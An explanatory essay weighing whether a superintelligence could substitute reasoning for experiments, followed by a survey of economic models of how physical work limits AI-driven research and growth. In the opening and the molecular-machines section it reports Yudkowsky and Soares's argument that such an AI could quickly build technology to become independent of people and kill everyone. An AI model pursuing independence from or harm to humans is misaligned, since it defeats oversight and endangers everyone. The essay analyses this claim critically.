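Chipmakers learn to raise a factory's yield mainly by running wafers through it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at every kind of reasoning) would need far fewer experiments than people do. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that such an AI would probably kill everyone, and part of their argument is that it could invent powerful technology quickly.

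### The argument that thought replaces tests

In an online supplement to the book, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept the logic of Amdahl's law but deny that the time spent on experiments is fixed. Their case has three premises:

- Existing data hold unused information. A better reasoner may realise that past observations already answer a question, so nobody has to run the test.
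- A better reasoner can redesign tests. It might find a quicker test that is just as reliable, run many crude tests side by side, combine several questions in one messy experiment and untangle the results, or build equipment that does experiments faster.
- A design can allow for several answers. If an AI has ten good guesses about how something works, it might build a device that works in all ten cases and skip the test.

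When tests are expensive, people already replace some of them with reasoning. Programmers release software that doesn't quite work and fix it later, while engineers spend years getting a space probe right before launch. But the engineers also expose the probe to vibration, cold and heat on the ground, so they replace tests in space with cheaper tests on Earth as well as with reasoning.

### Unused information in old data

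Yudkowsky first argued that data holds more information than people extract from it in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story about an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit a second, and stop after about seven weeks. The message is a half-megabyte picture of another universe. Two more pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and by the time the third comes, people have worked out much of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

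*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, argues that webcam footage of the apple would not be enough. Two 100-gram apples that start half a metre apart each move only about a nanometre in ten seconds under their mutual gravity. A gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. A webcam therefore can't show that masses attract each other, let alone reveal the tiny differences between Einstein's predictions and Newton's. More frames would mostly repeat what the first few showed. To measure the attraction between objects in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance with heavy lead balls and shield it from draughts.

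Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would have relativity among its hypotheses, not that it would believe it. One commenter on titotal's essay adds that Einstein's equations may be about as simple as Newton's when written from first principles, so a reasoner who favours simple laws might take Einstein's seriously early on. Both sides can be right, because mathematics can supply possible theories, but choosing between them takes an observation on which their predictions differ.

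The history of relativity supports the premise better than the apple does. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the theory waited eight years for a test on new data, without holding up any real scientific progress. Einstein completed it in November 1915, and astronomers tested it during the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919, three and a half years later. The wait was eight years only if counted from 1911, when Einstein predicted how much the Sun would bend passing starlight. His theory was unfinished then, and the prediction was half the correct size. Expeditions tried to measure the bending at an eclipse in 1914, but war stopped one and clouds stopped another. Einstein then corrected his prediction by reasoning, before anyone measured the bending.

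Einstein's general theory of relativity, finished in 1915, also explained why Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known of a discrepancy since 1859, so the evidence had been available for 56 years before anyone interpreted it correctly. Many had suspected an unseen planet, which was reasonable, because a similar discrepancy in the orbit of Uranus had led them to Neptune in 1846. A better reasoner might have found general relativity decades earlier, but only by using the precise measurements of Mercury's position that astronomers had made over generations.

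### How much one test can reveal

There is an exact limit on what a test can show. If a test has k possible outcomes, it can separate hypotheses into at most k groups, because it can't distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same outcome. A series of n such tests can separate at most kⁿ groups. Finding the one true hypothesis among N therefore takes, in the worst case, at least this many tests:

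tests needed ≥ log N ÷ log k

Ten yes-or-no tests can separate at most 1,024 (2¹⁰) hypotheses. Yudkowsky similarly acknowledges that one more bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability.

Drug researchers are limited by the tests they can carry out long before they reach the limit on information. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), by Pfizer researcher Hendrik Luuk, cites an estimate of 10³³ possible drug-like molecules. If exactly one of them cured a disease, 110 yes-or-no results could in principle identify it. But the first test would have to try half of the molecules at once, and a sample with one copy of each would weigh hundreds of thousands of tonnes.

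People need far fewer tests when they can test many items together. Suppose one item among 1,024 is faulty and each test takes a day. Testers can number the items from 0 to 1,023 in binary, writing each number as ten digits that are each 0 or 1, and then make ten pools. The first pool contains every item whose first digit is 1, the second every item whose second digit is 1, and so on. A pool fails its test only if it contains the faulty item, so the ten results give the digits of that item's number, with 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass.

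| Method | Most tests needed | Most days needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test single items, one after another | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Test single items, all at once | 1,023 | 1 |
| Test half of the remaining items each day | 10 | 10 |
| Test ten overlapping pools, all at once | 10 | 1 |

The last item never needs a test, because it must be faulty if all the others pass. Using ten overlapping pools saves both equipment and time, and the only extra work is the thinking needed to design them.

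Pooling works only if one faulty item is still detectable among 511 good ones, which a weak chemical signal might not be. There must also be only one fault. If items 1 and 2 are both faulty, the results point to item 3, which is good. The tester also needs a complete list of possibilities in advance. Researchers who don't yet know what to ask next must wait for each result before designing the next test, and pooling can't remove that kind of serial depth.

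Similarly, running many crude tests side by side works if their errors are independent. If each test is right 80% of the time, the majority result of 15 tests is then right 99.6% of the time. But if a drug harms the liver and all 15 tests use skin cells, they may all miss the harm for the same reason.

### Why better measurements barely extend some forecasts

Chaotic systems set another limit. In such a system a small error in measuring the starting conditions keeps doubling until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every d days, a forecast stays useful for about:

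useful days = d × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ starting error)

Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day and the largest acceptable error is 1,000 times the starting error. The forecast is then useful for about ten days, and each thousandfold improvement in the starting measurements adds about ten more. Real weather is even harder to predict, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones.

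A superintelligence couldn't reason its way past this limit, but it could often avoid the problem by choosing designs that behave predictably, as engineers prefer to do. A marble in a bowl will predictably end up at the bottom, whereas nobody can predict which way a pencil balanced on its tip will fall. The limit matters more for systems that people can't redesign, such as the weather or an economy.

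### Building for more than one answer

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their third premise with the satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS). NTS-2, a forerunner of those satellites, went into orbit in June 1977. Relativity predicted that its clock would run fast by about 38 microseconds a day, but some people involved in the project doubted it, so the engineers built in a correction that they could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days, found that the clock's rate matched the prediction to within about 1%, and then switched it on. Yudkowsky and Soares's account differs slightly from this record, because they say the satellites carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

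The switch let the engineers launch before the argument was settled, but they still made the measurement and used it to choose the setting. Los Alamos could have similarly protected itself by putting equal effort into both plutonium designs from the start.

Preparing a design for every possible answer takes much more work as the number of questions grows. One yes-or-no question needs two designs, but ten independent ones could need 1,024. Engineers can sometimes cover many cases with one safety margin, for example by making a bridge much stronger than it should need to be. This works when the uncertainty is about an amount, such as the weight of traffic, but it doesn't help someone who has yet to learn which of many proteins causes a disease.

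### The Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read all human DNA, as their example of people finding a bottleneck and removing it. They are right that it finished two years ahead of its 15-year plan and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, but they are wrong to place most of the work in the final two years. The fastest progress came earlier, when coverage rose from about 10% to over 90% in the roughly 15 months ending in mid-2000. New sequencing machines made much of the rapid progress possible, and competition from a private company, Celera, added urgency.

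The example therefore supports the claim that people can speed up experiments, but it is weaker evidence that reasoning can replace them. The sequence published in 2003 also lacked about 8% of the genome. Much of the missing DNA consisted of long repeats, and the machines of the time read only short fragments. Different arrangements of the repeats would have produced the same fragments, so no amount of reasoning about those fragments could have shown which arrangement was correct. Scientists filled the gaps in 2022 with machines that read much longer stretches.

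### The case for an experimental bottleneck

Luuk argues that intelligence can reduce wasted experiments but can't remove the necessary ones. Archimedes was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the mathematics and measurements that Einstein inherited. Even a correct theory may be slow to test. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964 and detected it in 2012, after building the Large Hadron Collider. They still made good use of the theory during those 48 years, so waiting for proof did not stop all progress.

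Luuk also built a simple model of research. An agent picks one hypothesis at a time to test. With probability b it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random, in which case a share r of its picks turn out to be useful. Its chance of a useful test is b + (1 − b) × r, so a smarter agent gains this much over an ordinary one:

speed-up = (b₁ + (1 − b₁) × r) ÷ (b₂ + (1 − b₂) × r)

Here b₁ belongs to the smarter agent and b₂ to the ordinary one. If b₁ is 0.9, b₂ is 0.1, and one in 20 randomly picked hypotheses is useful, the smarter agent makes progress 6.2 times as fast. With these values, the speed-up can't exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine, however rare useful hypotheses become.

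Luuk ran simulations in which agents worked through a set of linked hypotheses, and each physical test took 100 units of time. The ordinary agent took 8,753 units on average, the smarter one 979, and an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis 902. Perfect judgement saved little additional time because the remaining tests were necessary. When most of the knowledge was already in place and there were no added dead ends, the smarter agent was only 1.8 times faster than the ordinary one. Luuk calls this a dilemma for people who expect sudden leaps, because intelligence helps most when useful hypotheses are rare, but in physical research those problems also need slow tests.

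The model shows why choosing well isn't enough, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The ceiling of nine is the ratio of two numbers that Luuk chose, and it would rise to 1,000 if the ordinary agent picked almost entirely at random. The model also assumes that each test takes a fixed time and that hypotheses are tested one at a time, and it leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone. These assumptions exclude most of what Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

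Luuk answers part of this objection. A new measurement method needs testing too, so the first use of a faster one still takes time, though he accepts that later tests could then become much faster. He also argues that more informative experiments would reduce the number of experiments only by a constant factor. The pooled tests are a counterexample, since their saving grows with the size of the problem. Pooling cuts the number of tests about 100-fold for 1,024 items and about 50,000-fold for a million.

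Other sceptics doubt that intelligence can rise much further in useful ways. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, collects several of their arguments. François Chollet, who designs tests of AI ability, compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which changes little once the ball is nearly round. The investor Clifford Sosin argues that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts better but doesn't produce new facts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already close to the best possible performance in many tasks because the outcomes are partly random. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

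Smith thinks AI could matter greatly even if the sceptics are right about intelligence. His example is Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for ASML's lithography machines. Its skill is spread across many employees, who each know different tricks and can't explain them all. An AI connected to cameras and sensors throughout such a factory could notice patterns that no single employee sees and suggest small changes. This would draw more information from work that people already do. The factory would still have to try the changes, but it could learn from each one sooner.

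### The dispute over molecular machines

The two sides disagree most sharply about molecular machines, which would build things by putting individual molecules or atoms in chosen places. Some proposed versions could also copy themselves. Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence could develop such machines quickly and use them to become independent of people. Whether it could do so quickly depends largely on how many experiments the machines would require.

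The case that molecular machines are possible starts with living cells. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, describes kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along fibres inside a cell at up to 200 steps a second. Ribosomes assemble proteins from genetic instructions, and algae are solar-powered factories that can double in number within a day. The engineer Eric Drexler made a similar argument when he popularised the idea in the 1980s. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) calls it his most compelling argument.

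Yudkowsky and Soares also think designers could do much better than evolution, which works through small changes that each have to be useful. A giraffe's laryngeal nerve runs from the brain down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and returns to the throat, because evolution kept lengthening a route that was direct in fish. Evolution also produced proteins held in shape by weak forces, which makes them easy to modify by mutation, whereas a designer could use the much stronger bonds found in diamond. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the particular technologies in their book speculative, but they are more confident that a superintelligence's technology would come close to physical limits.

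Chemists have objected for decades to the idea of machines that build things atom by atom. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued that such machines would need enzymes, and that enzymes need water. Lecture notes by LaBean (2006) summarise his debate with Drexler, who replied that scientists had already moved single atoms with a microscope's tip. Smalley was wrong about water, since some enzymes work in organic solvents. But moving an atom across a surface is much easier than building a machine out of atoms.

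Simulations of the same molecular tool can give very different results. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by titotal, describes a group that formed in the early 2000s and hoped to have working molecular factories by 2030. Its theorists designed a tool to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In one set of simulations, the better version of the tool failed four times out of five because the atoms tended to stay attached when it pulled away. In a later, more advanced simulation, it succeeded every time.

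Only an experiment could show which simulation to trust, and the group had just one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty. His team spent ten months trying to photograph the atoms on a diamond surface and obtained only a few blurred images. It then switched to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and managed to flip atoms between two positions using mechanical force. Better theorists might have recommended silicon sooner, but the trouble with diamond came from practical details of preparing the surface and the microscope's tip.

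Such experiments are hard to avoid because the alternative takes so much computation. Physicists know the equations that govern atoms and electrons, but the computation needed to solve them exactly on an ordinary computer grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations. The computation for a common one grows roughly as the cube of the system's size, so ten times as many atoms require about 1,000 times as much. A more accurate method scales as the seventh power, so the same increase requires ten million times as much. Some of titotal's critics note that designing molecular machines might take more computing power than an AI could build without them.

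Others reply that a designer doesn't have to simulate a whole machine in full detail. In a discussion of *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* (2023), one commenter suggests using detailed simulations only for the basic parts, as engineers do with transistors, and simulations that need less computation for the machine that combines them. Another reply is that sceptics in 2008 would have dismissed the prediction of protein shapes, which AlphaFold later achieved with much less than superintelligence. A designer could also choose unusually predictable proteins.

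AlphaFold shows why it is risky to declare a problem unsolvable, but it learned from decades of measurements. Similarly, according to the original post, an experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works first time because its components are thoroughly tested and behave predictably. Nobody has a comparable catalogue of parts for machines that aren't based on biology. An AI would probably have to run many experiments to create one, after which new designs might come quickly.

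How long that would take is mostly guesswork. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, written by supporters of the technology, says that people can calculate how a molecular machine would behave but can only guess when someone will build it. Yudkowsky wrongly predicted in 1999 that the technology would arrive by 2010. In 2023 titotal guessed that it was at least 60 years away at the existing rate of research, but that was before AI could do much of the theoretical work. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* says it is highly uncertain whether self-replicating versions are possible.

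In the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal and a critic agreed that some self-replicating machine more impressive than a bacterium is very likely to be physically possible. The critic gave roughly even odds that a million superintelligences could develop something very powerful within a few years. But titotal doubted that they could do it in one year, because assembling enough laboratories might take longer than that. In titotal's view, human technicians would work at a human pace, and people would have to build any automated laboratories first. The critic thought that people following expert instructions could work much faster than usual, and that a specialised automated laboratory might take less than a year to build, or a couple of years at most.

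## How much of research and work is physical, and what that does to growth

Economists ask how far the remaining physical work would hold back research and the wider economy if digital labour became almost free. Their estimates for automating all work done on computers range from about a fifth more output to more than ten times as much. The estimates differ mostly because they use different values for the share of work that is physical and for how easily digital work can replace physical work.

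### What research money buys

According to Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), staff account for about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics. The remaining third pays for buildings, equipment, materials and computers.

These figures give only a range for the physical share of research. Suppose the third of spending that doesn't go to staff is split evenly between computing and physical needs (laboratories, instruments and materials), so that each makes up 17% of the total. Staff costs could be physical or digital, because a biologist may be paid both to write code and to dissect mice. The physical share could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 83%. Only a record of how researchers spend their hours would narrow that range much further.

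An average also hides differences between fields. A mathematician needs little beyond a salary and a computer, while particle physicists need an accelerator. And spending shares don't show how much time physical work takes. A mouse colony may cost little to feed while it breeds, but the project still has to wait for it. Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed eight biomedical researchers, who estimated that physical work took 27% of their projects' time. That kind of figure is more useful because it measures time, but it comes from very few people.

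### How much work people can do from home

Work that people can do remotely is a convenient stand-in for digital labour across the whole economy. In an article for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett used the language model GPT-4o to label every task in O*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do. It classified 34% of the tasks as remote, and the labels looked accurate when Barnett checked a small random sample.

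The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used the same database during the 2020 pandemic. They concluded that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid about 46% of all wages.

The two results are similar but don't fit together well. If people can do 37% of jobs entirely from home, the share of remote tasks should be higher than that, since many other jobs include some computer work. Yet Barnett found that the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. That figure is a share of occupations rather than workers, which may explain some of the difference.

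Dingel and Neiman also used a different method, based on survey answers about working conditions, such as whether people worked outdoors every day or used email less than once a month. A job can count as remote by these measures and still include tasks that must be done in person. Barnett suspects that the purpose mattered too. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know which jobs could continue in a pandemic, when patients accepted a video call instead of a visit to the doctor, while Barnett was asking which tasks an AI with a computer could take over.

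The digital share is much larger by other measures. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) reports several of these measures from US surveys for 2023.

| Measure of American work | Share that counts as digital |
|---|---|
| Occupations whose five most important tasks are all remote (Barnett) | 13% |
| Tasks that people can do remotely (Barnett) | 34% |
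| Jobs that people can do entirely from home (Dingel and Neiman) | 37% |
| Employment outside manual occupations (Kording and Marinescu) | 56% |
| Workers who use a keyboard (Kording and Marinescu) | 66% |
| Workers who don't need to use their feet or legs (Kording and Marinescu) | 70% |

The last three rows probably overstate how much work an AI could do through a computer. A nurse types notes but spends most of a shift with patients. Kording and Marinescu classify surgery and classroom teaching as physical because somebody has to be in the room, but the feet-or-legs measure in their calculations would miss many people who do such work. A digital share of about a third is therefore a reasonable starting point.

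### A formula for replacing one kind of work with another

Economists often describe an economy's output with a constant-elasticity production function. In Barnett's version, with the general level of technology left out, it is:

Y = (α × R^ρ + (1 − α) × N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of non-remote work, and α is the weight on remote work. The number ρ determines how well one kind of work can replace the other:

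elasticity of substitution = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

If the elasticity is below 1, an industry shrinks in importance as machines take it over, as farming did. Farming once made up most of the economy in many countries, but now accounts for 1–2% of American output, because people don't eat ten times as much when food becomes cheap. If the elasticity is above 1, the industry becomes a larger part of the economy, as British textiles did during the Industrial Revolution when powered looms made cloth cheaper.

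Suppose α is 0.34, in line with Barnett's share of remote tasks, and R, N and Y all start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.34 ÷ R + 0.66 ÷ N)

AI can at most shrink the first term to zero, however much remote labour it supplies, so output can't rise above 1 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.5 times its starting level. This is Amdahl's law again, with remote work as the part that gets faster.

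People who lose remote jobs could raise that ceiling by taking physical ones. If remote workers make up 34% of the workforce and half of them switch, the physical workforce grows by about a quarter, from 66% to 83% of the original total, which lifts the ceiling to about 1.9 times.

With an elasticity of 10, output has no ceiling, and a hundredfold rise in remote labour multiplies it by about 31. The next table gives more cases, all with non-remote work unchanged.

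| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the remote labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | With unlimited remote labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 10 | No limit |
| 4 | 3.5 | 26 | 241 | No limit |
| 10 | 3.8 | 31 | 303 | No limit |

Whether the elasticity is above or below 1 matters far more than whether it is 4 or 10. The gap between the rows also widens as remote labour increases. With ten times the remote labour, output in the last row is less than three times as high as in the first, but with 1,000 times the remote labour, it is 200 times as high. Small changes in the past therefore provide little evidence about the effects of very large ones in the future.

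Barnett considers a rise of 100 to 1,000 times possible if data centres host tens of billions of digital workers. He treats an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, taken from studies of how readily people replace food with other goods, as a pessimistic lower bound. He thinks a tenfold expansion of the US economy is probable. If that took a decade, growth would exceed 25% a year.

### What the pandemic showed

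The main evidence for a high elasticity comes from 2020, when roughly a third of American workers switched to working from home. GDP fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Barnett points out that many economists had predicted a larger fall, and that much of the decline may have happened because millions of people stopped working altogether. When he fitted the production function to US data since 2008, he got an elasticity of 12.9, though he warns against trusting the exact number.

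He also uses studies of skilled and unskilled labour, on the grounds that remote work mostly uses the brain. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most were between 1 and 3. It also found signs that researchers were more likely to publish low estimates, which would put the true value nearer 4.

The pandemic is weaker evidence than it looks because the tasks that moved online were the ones people could most easily do there. Many nurses, farm workers and warehouse staff kept going to work, so the pandemic didn't test how the economy would manage with too few of them. Large government payments also supported spending. Barnett acknowledges that output may have held up because a large share of office work didn't need to be done in an office, and that GDP may not reflect a fall in quality when doctors saw patients by video.

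Barnett replies that if more work is remote than people thought, AI can take over more of it, so the effect would still be large. That is true up to a point. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a remote share of 60%, unlimited remote labour would multiply output by 2.5, which is a big change but far less than tenfold.

A job's skill level is also a poor guide to whether it can be done remotely. A surgeon has to be in the operating theatre, while a data-entry clerk, who may have no degree, can work from anywhere.

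Even a correct measurement of today's average elasticity can't rule out a bottleneck later. In a hypothetical economy that produces only courses, an online course takes three hours of remote work and one hour of physical work, such as setting up cameras. A classroom course takes one hour of remote work and three of physical work. Students like both equally.

| Hours of remote work | Hours of physical work | Online courses | Classroom courses | Total |
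|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 75 |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Both kinds of course need physical work. Up to 300 hours of remote work, an extra hour of either remote or physical work adds a quarter of a course, because the economy can switch from classroom courses to online ones. Beyond that, there are no classroom courses left to replace, and more remote work adds nothing. An economist who measured the elasticity only below 300 hours would conclude that remote and physical work are perfect substitutes.

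A real economy has far more products to switch between, so its limit could be much higher than double. People could also invent courses that need less physical work. Data from 2020 can't show how far either process would go, because remote labour didn't become anything like 100 times as plentiful.

### Where more intelligence stops helping

Kording and Marinescu start from the view that physical work is a bottleneck. Their model divides the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector, each with its own capital and workers, and combines the two with a constant-elasticity formula. Arms, shovels and excavators change the world, and intelligence makes those changes useful. Even with a perfect controller that wasted no movement, an excavator could dig only as fast as its engine allowed. Similarly, AI can improve teaching materials, but a teacher still has to run the classroom.

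Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity of substitution between the intelligence and physical sectors at 0.6. If AI then grows without limit and the physical sector stays the same, output levels off, which they call intelligence saturation. Output levels off because they chose an elasticity below 1, so the model can't be evidence that this would happen. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly. They borrowed the number from studies of how capital and labour replace each other in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour the intelligence input.

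Saturation need not come early. If the two sectors start with equal outputs, an elasticity of 0.6 gives:

highest output ÷ starting output = (weight on the physical sector)^(−1.5)

A weight of 0.66 would cap output at 1.9 times its starting level. Kording and Marinescu use a weight of 0.20, which raises the cap to about 11 times. They chose that weight to illustrate a possible path for wages, rather than basing it on data. An economy with a firm physical bottleneck could therefore still grow many times over before reaching it.

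In the illustrative scenario, wages rise and then fall as AI takes over intelligence tasks and workers move into physical jobs. At first, cheap intelligence makes those jobs more productive, but later the crowding of workers into them pushes wages down. More physical capital, such as machines and buildings, makes the rise larger. If the amount of AI doubles every six months during the transition, wages rise and then level off instead of falling.

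History gives the idea some support. Studies that Kording and Marinescu cite found that computers and communications technology added no more than one percentage point a year to growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, although computing became vastly cheaper. This shows that making one input cheap isn't enough when others stay scarce. But those computers could take over far fewer tasks than current AI can. The evidence on chatbots that Kording and Marinescu cite is also out of date. For example, a 2024 survey found that generative AI saved American workers 1.4% of their time.

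### How much faster research could go

Benjamin Jones applies similar reasoning to research. In his model, a laboratory has a fixed budget for people and machines, and gives each task to whichever does it more cheaply. How much AI speeds up progress depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks act as bottlenecks.

Jones mostly sets the strength of the bottlenecks at a value equivalent to an elasticity of 0.5. An earlier study he co-wrote estimated a median of about that value across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. But it compared different combinations of people, so it is only indirect evidence about combining people with machines.

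Suppose machines take a third of the budget and become infinitely productive at all their present tasks. Progress then speeds up 2.25 times. Half of the improvement comes from the machines themselves, which let the same staff achieve 1.5 times as much. The rest comes from money. The laboratory no longer needs to pay for machine work, so it can afford 1.5 times as many staff, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. For unlimited productivity, the general rule is:

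highest speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the original budget spent on tasks that AI does not improve)²

This first case is generous, because laboratory machines include microscopes, centrifuges and telescopes, and better AI doesn't make those infinitely productive. If AI improves only half of the machine tasks, the maximum speed-up is 1.44.

Jones calculates that the limit rises to 4 times if AI also takes over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, and to 225 times if it takes over 90%. Those figures again assume that every machine in the laboratory becomes infinitely productive. The same formula can be used to calculate the limit if the machines that account for half of machine spending, which is a sixth of the whole budget, don't improve.

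| Share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over | Highest speed-up if all machines improve without limit | Highest speed-up if half of the machine spending is unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| 100% | No limit | 36 |

If half of the machine spending, a sixth of the budget, is unaffected, the highest speed-up falls from 225 times to 18. AI would also have to do more for research to go ten times faster, which is Jones's standard for transformative AI. It would have to take over about 78% of researchers' tasks, compared with about 53% if all machines improved without limit.

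The forecast therefore varies widely between fields, depending on how much of the work is physical. Benjamin Jones expects that a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, and events in mathematics in 2026 fit that expectation. He thinks progress might speed up only modestly in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the tasks.

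Past improvements in single tasks have also not sped up whole fields by as much. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take Jones a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not grown nearly as fast. In particle physics, computers transformed data analysis, but people still do a large share of the important work. AlphaFold made one step of drug design far faster without speeding up the whole process as much.

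Jones proposes measuring the shares directly, by breaking research projects into tasks and testing AI on each one. PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, did this for 20 machine-learning papers, dividing the work of replicating them into 8,316 tasks. The best AI could do 21% of the tasks. That score is now old, and replicating those papers is digital work. We would learn much more about physical limits from a similar test for biology or materials science.

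The model treats money as the only limit on research, so it leaves out the time experiments take. A laboratory that saves money on computing can buy more mice, but it can't make them breed faster. For projects that depend on slow biology, the speed-ups in the table are probably too high. They are too low if better reasoning can replace most experiments, because the true elasticity would then be above 0.5.

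Bottlenecks in the rest of the economy also limit the gains from faster research. If AI doubles the pace of software research but leaves construction research unchanged, houses still cost as much to build. Benjamin Jones therefore expects a smaller effect on overall growth than on the fastest fields. The effect could still be important, since a 1.44-fold speed-up would raise productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year. After 150 years of 2.6% growth, living standards would be about 50 times as high as today's.

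### Infinite software and weak links

Software gives a simple example of how little one abundant input might add. Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if machines could do everything that software does now, at infinite speed and no cost. With s as the share of GDP spent on those tasks and σ as the elasticity of substitution, the answer is:

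new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. If the elasticity of substitution between software and other goods and services is 0.5, infinite software would raise output by only about 2%, because everything else people need, such as roads and haircuts, would be as scarce as before.

The same formula applies to all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti assume makes up a third of the economy, or half of all workers' pay. Making this work infinitely productive would raise output by 19% with an elasticity of 0.3, by 50% with an elasticity of 0.5, and to 3.4 times its old level with an elasticity of 0.75.

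Charles Jones later published an essay on the subject in an economics journal, and the journal's managing editor summarised it in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The summary again gives a gain of 19%, but for replacing half of all economic inputs instead of a third. The formula produces that result if the elasticity is 0.2, so the choice of elasticity can cancel out a large difference in how much work AI takes over.

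These calculations include only the value of tasks that software or office workers do today. Free software would also take over other tasks, as spreadsheets took over work that clerks did on paper. To allow for this, Jones and Tonetti built a second model in which machines keep taking over more tasks, including research tasks, and the resulting ideas speed up further automation.

The study is based on American history since 1950. In every industry it covered, machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If automation had stopped in 1950 and machines had only kept improving at the tasks they already had, productivity growth in private businesses up to 2023 would have been 87% lower.

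These estimates depend on knowing when machines took over each task. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them each year. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' lead in private business could be as small as 0.1 percentage points a year, instead of at least 3.6.

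Their forecast has a slow case and a fast one.

| | Automation continues as in private business | The whole economy automates like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% a year by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Level of income | 13% above its old trend by 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

No real economy can reach infinite income, so the last entry means only that the model breaks down as growth accelerates without limit. In newer figures from Charles Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, growth reaches 13% in the fast case, while the slow case has barely changed. For comparison, American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet.

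Even the fast case takes decades, because people still do some of the essential tasks and improve at them slowly. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links. He still expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era.

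In this model, a weak link is a task that needs a person, whether or not the task is physical. The examples include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, but also negotiating a delicate business deal, which is mostly talk. The model also counts a task as automated once a machine does it, and assumes that the machine then improves quickly. But even if a robot planted and measured an entire trial of a new crop, the trial would still take a growing season. The forecast may therefore predict progress that is too slow in office work and too fast in biology.

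### Whether automation will come sooner

Critics of this forecast mostly accept the logic of weak links but dispute how long they will last. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than double the 13% in the newer version of the fast case. He expects robots to do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030. He argues that the elasticity will matter much less after that, because the remaining bottlenecks will be things like energy rather than human workers.

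He reasons that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when what a system learned from one task began to help it with others. The historical data behind the forecast end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. This is a fair criticism of extrapolating from past trends. But his main evidence for fast change now is that AI can complete increasingly long tasks on computers, and he has to assume that physical tasks will follow the same pattern. How well robots work and how fast their numbers could grow are separate questions.

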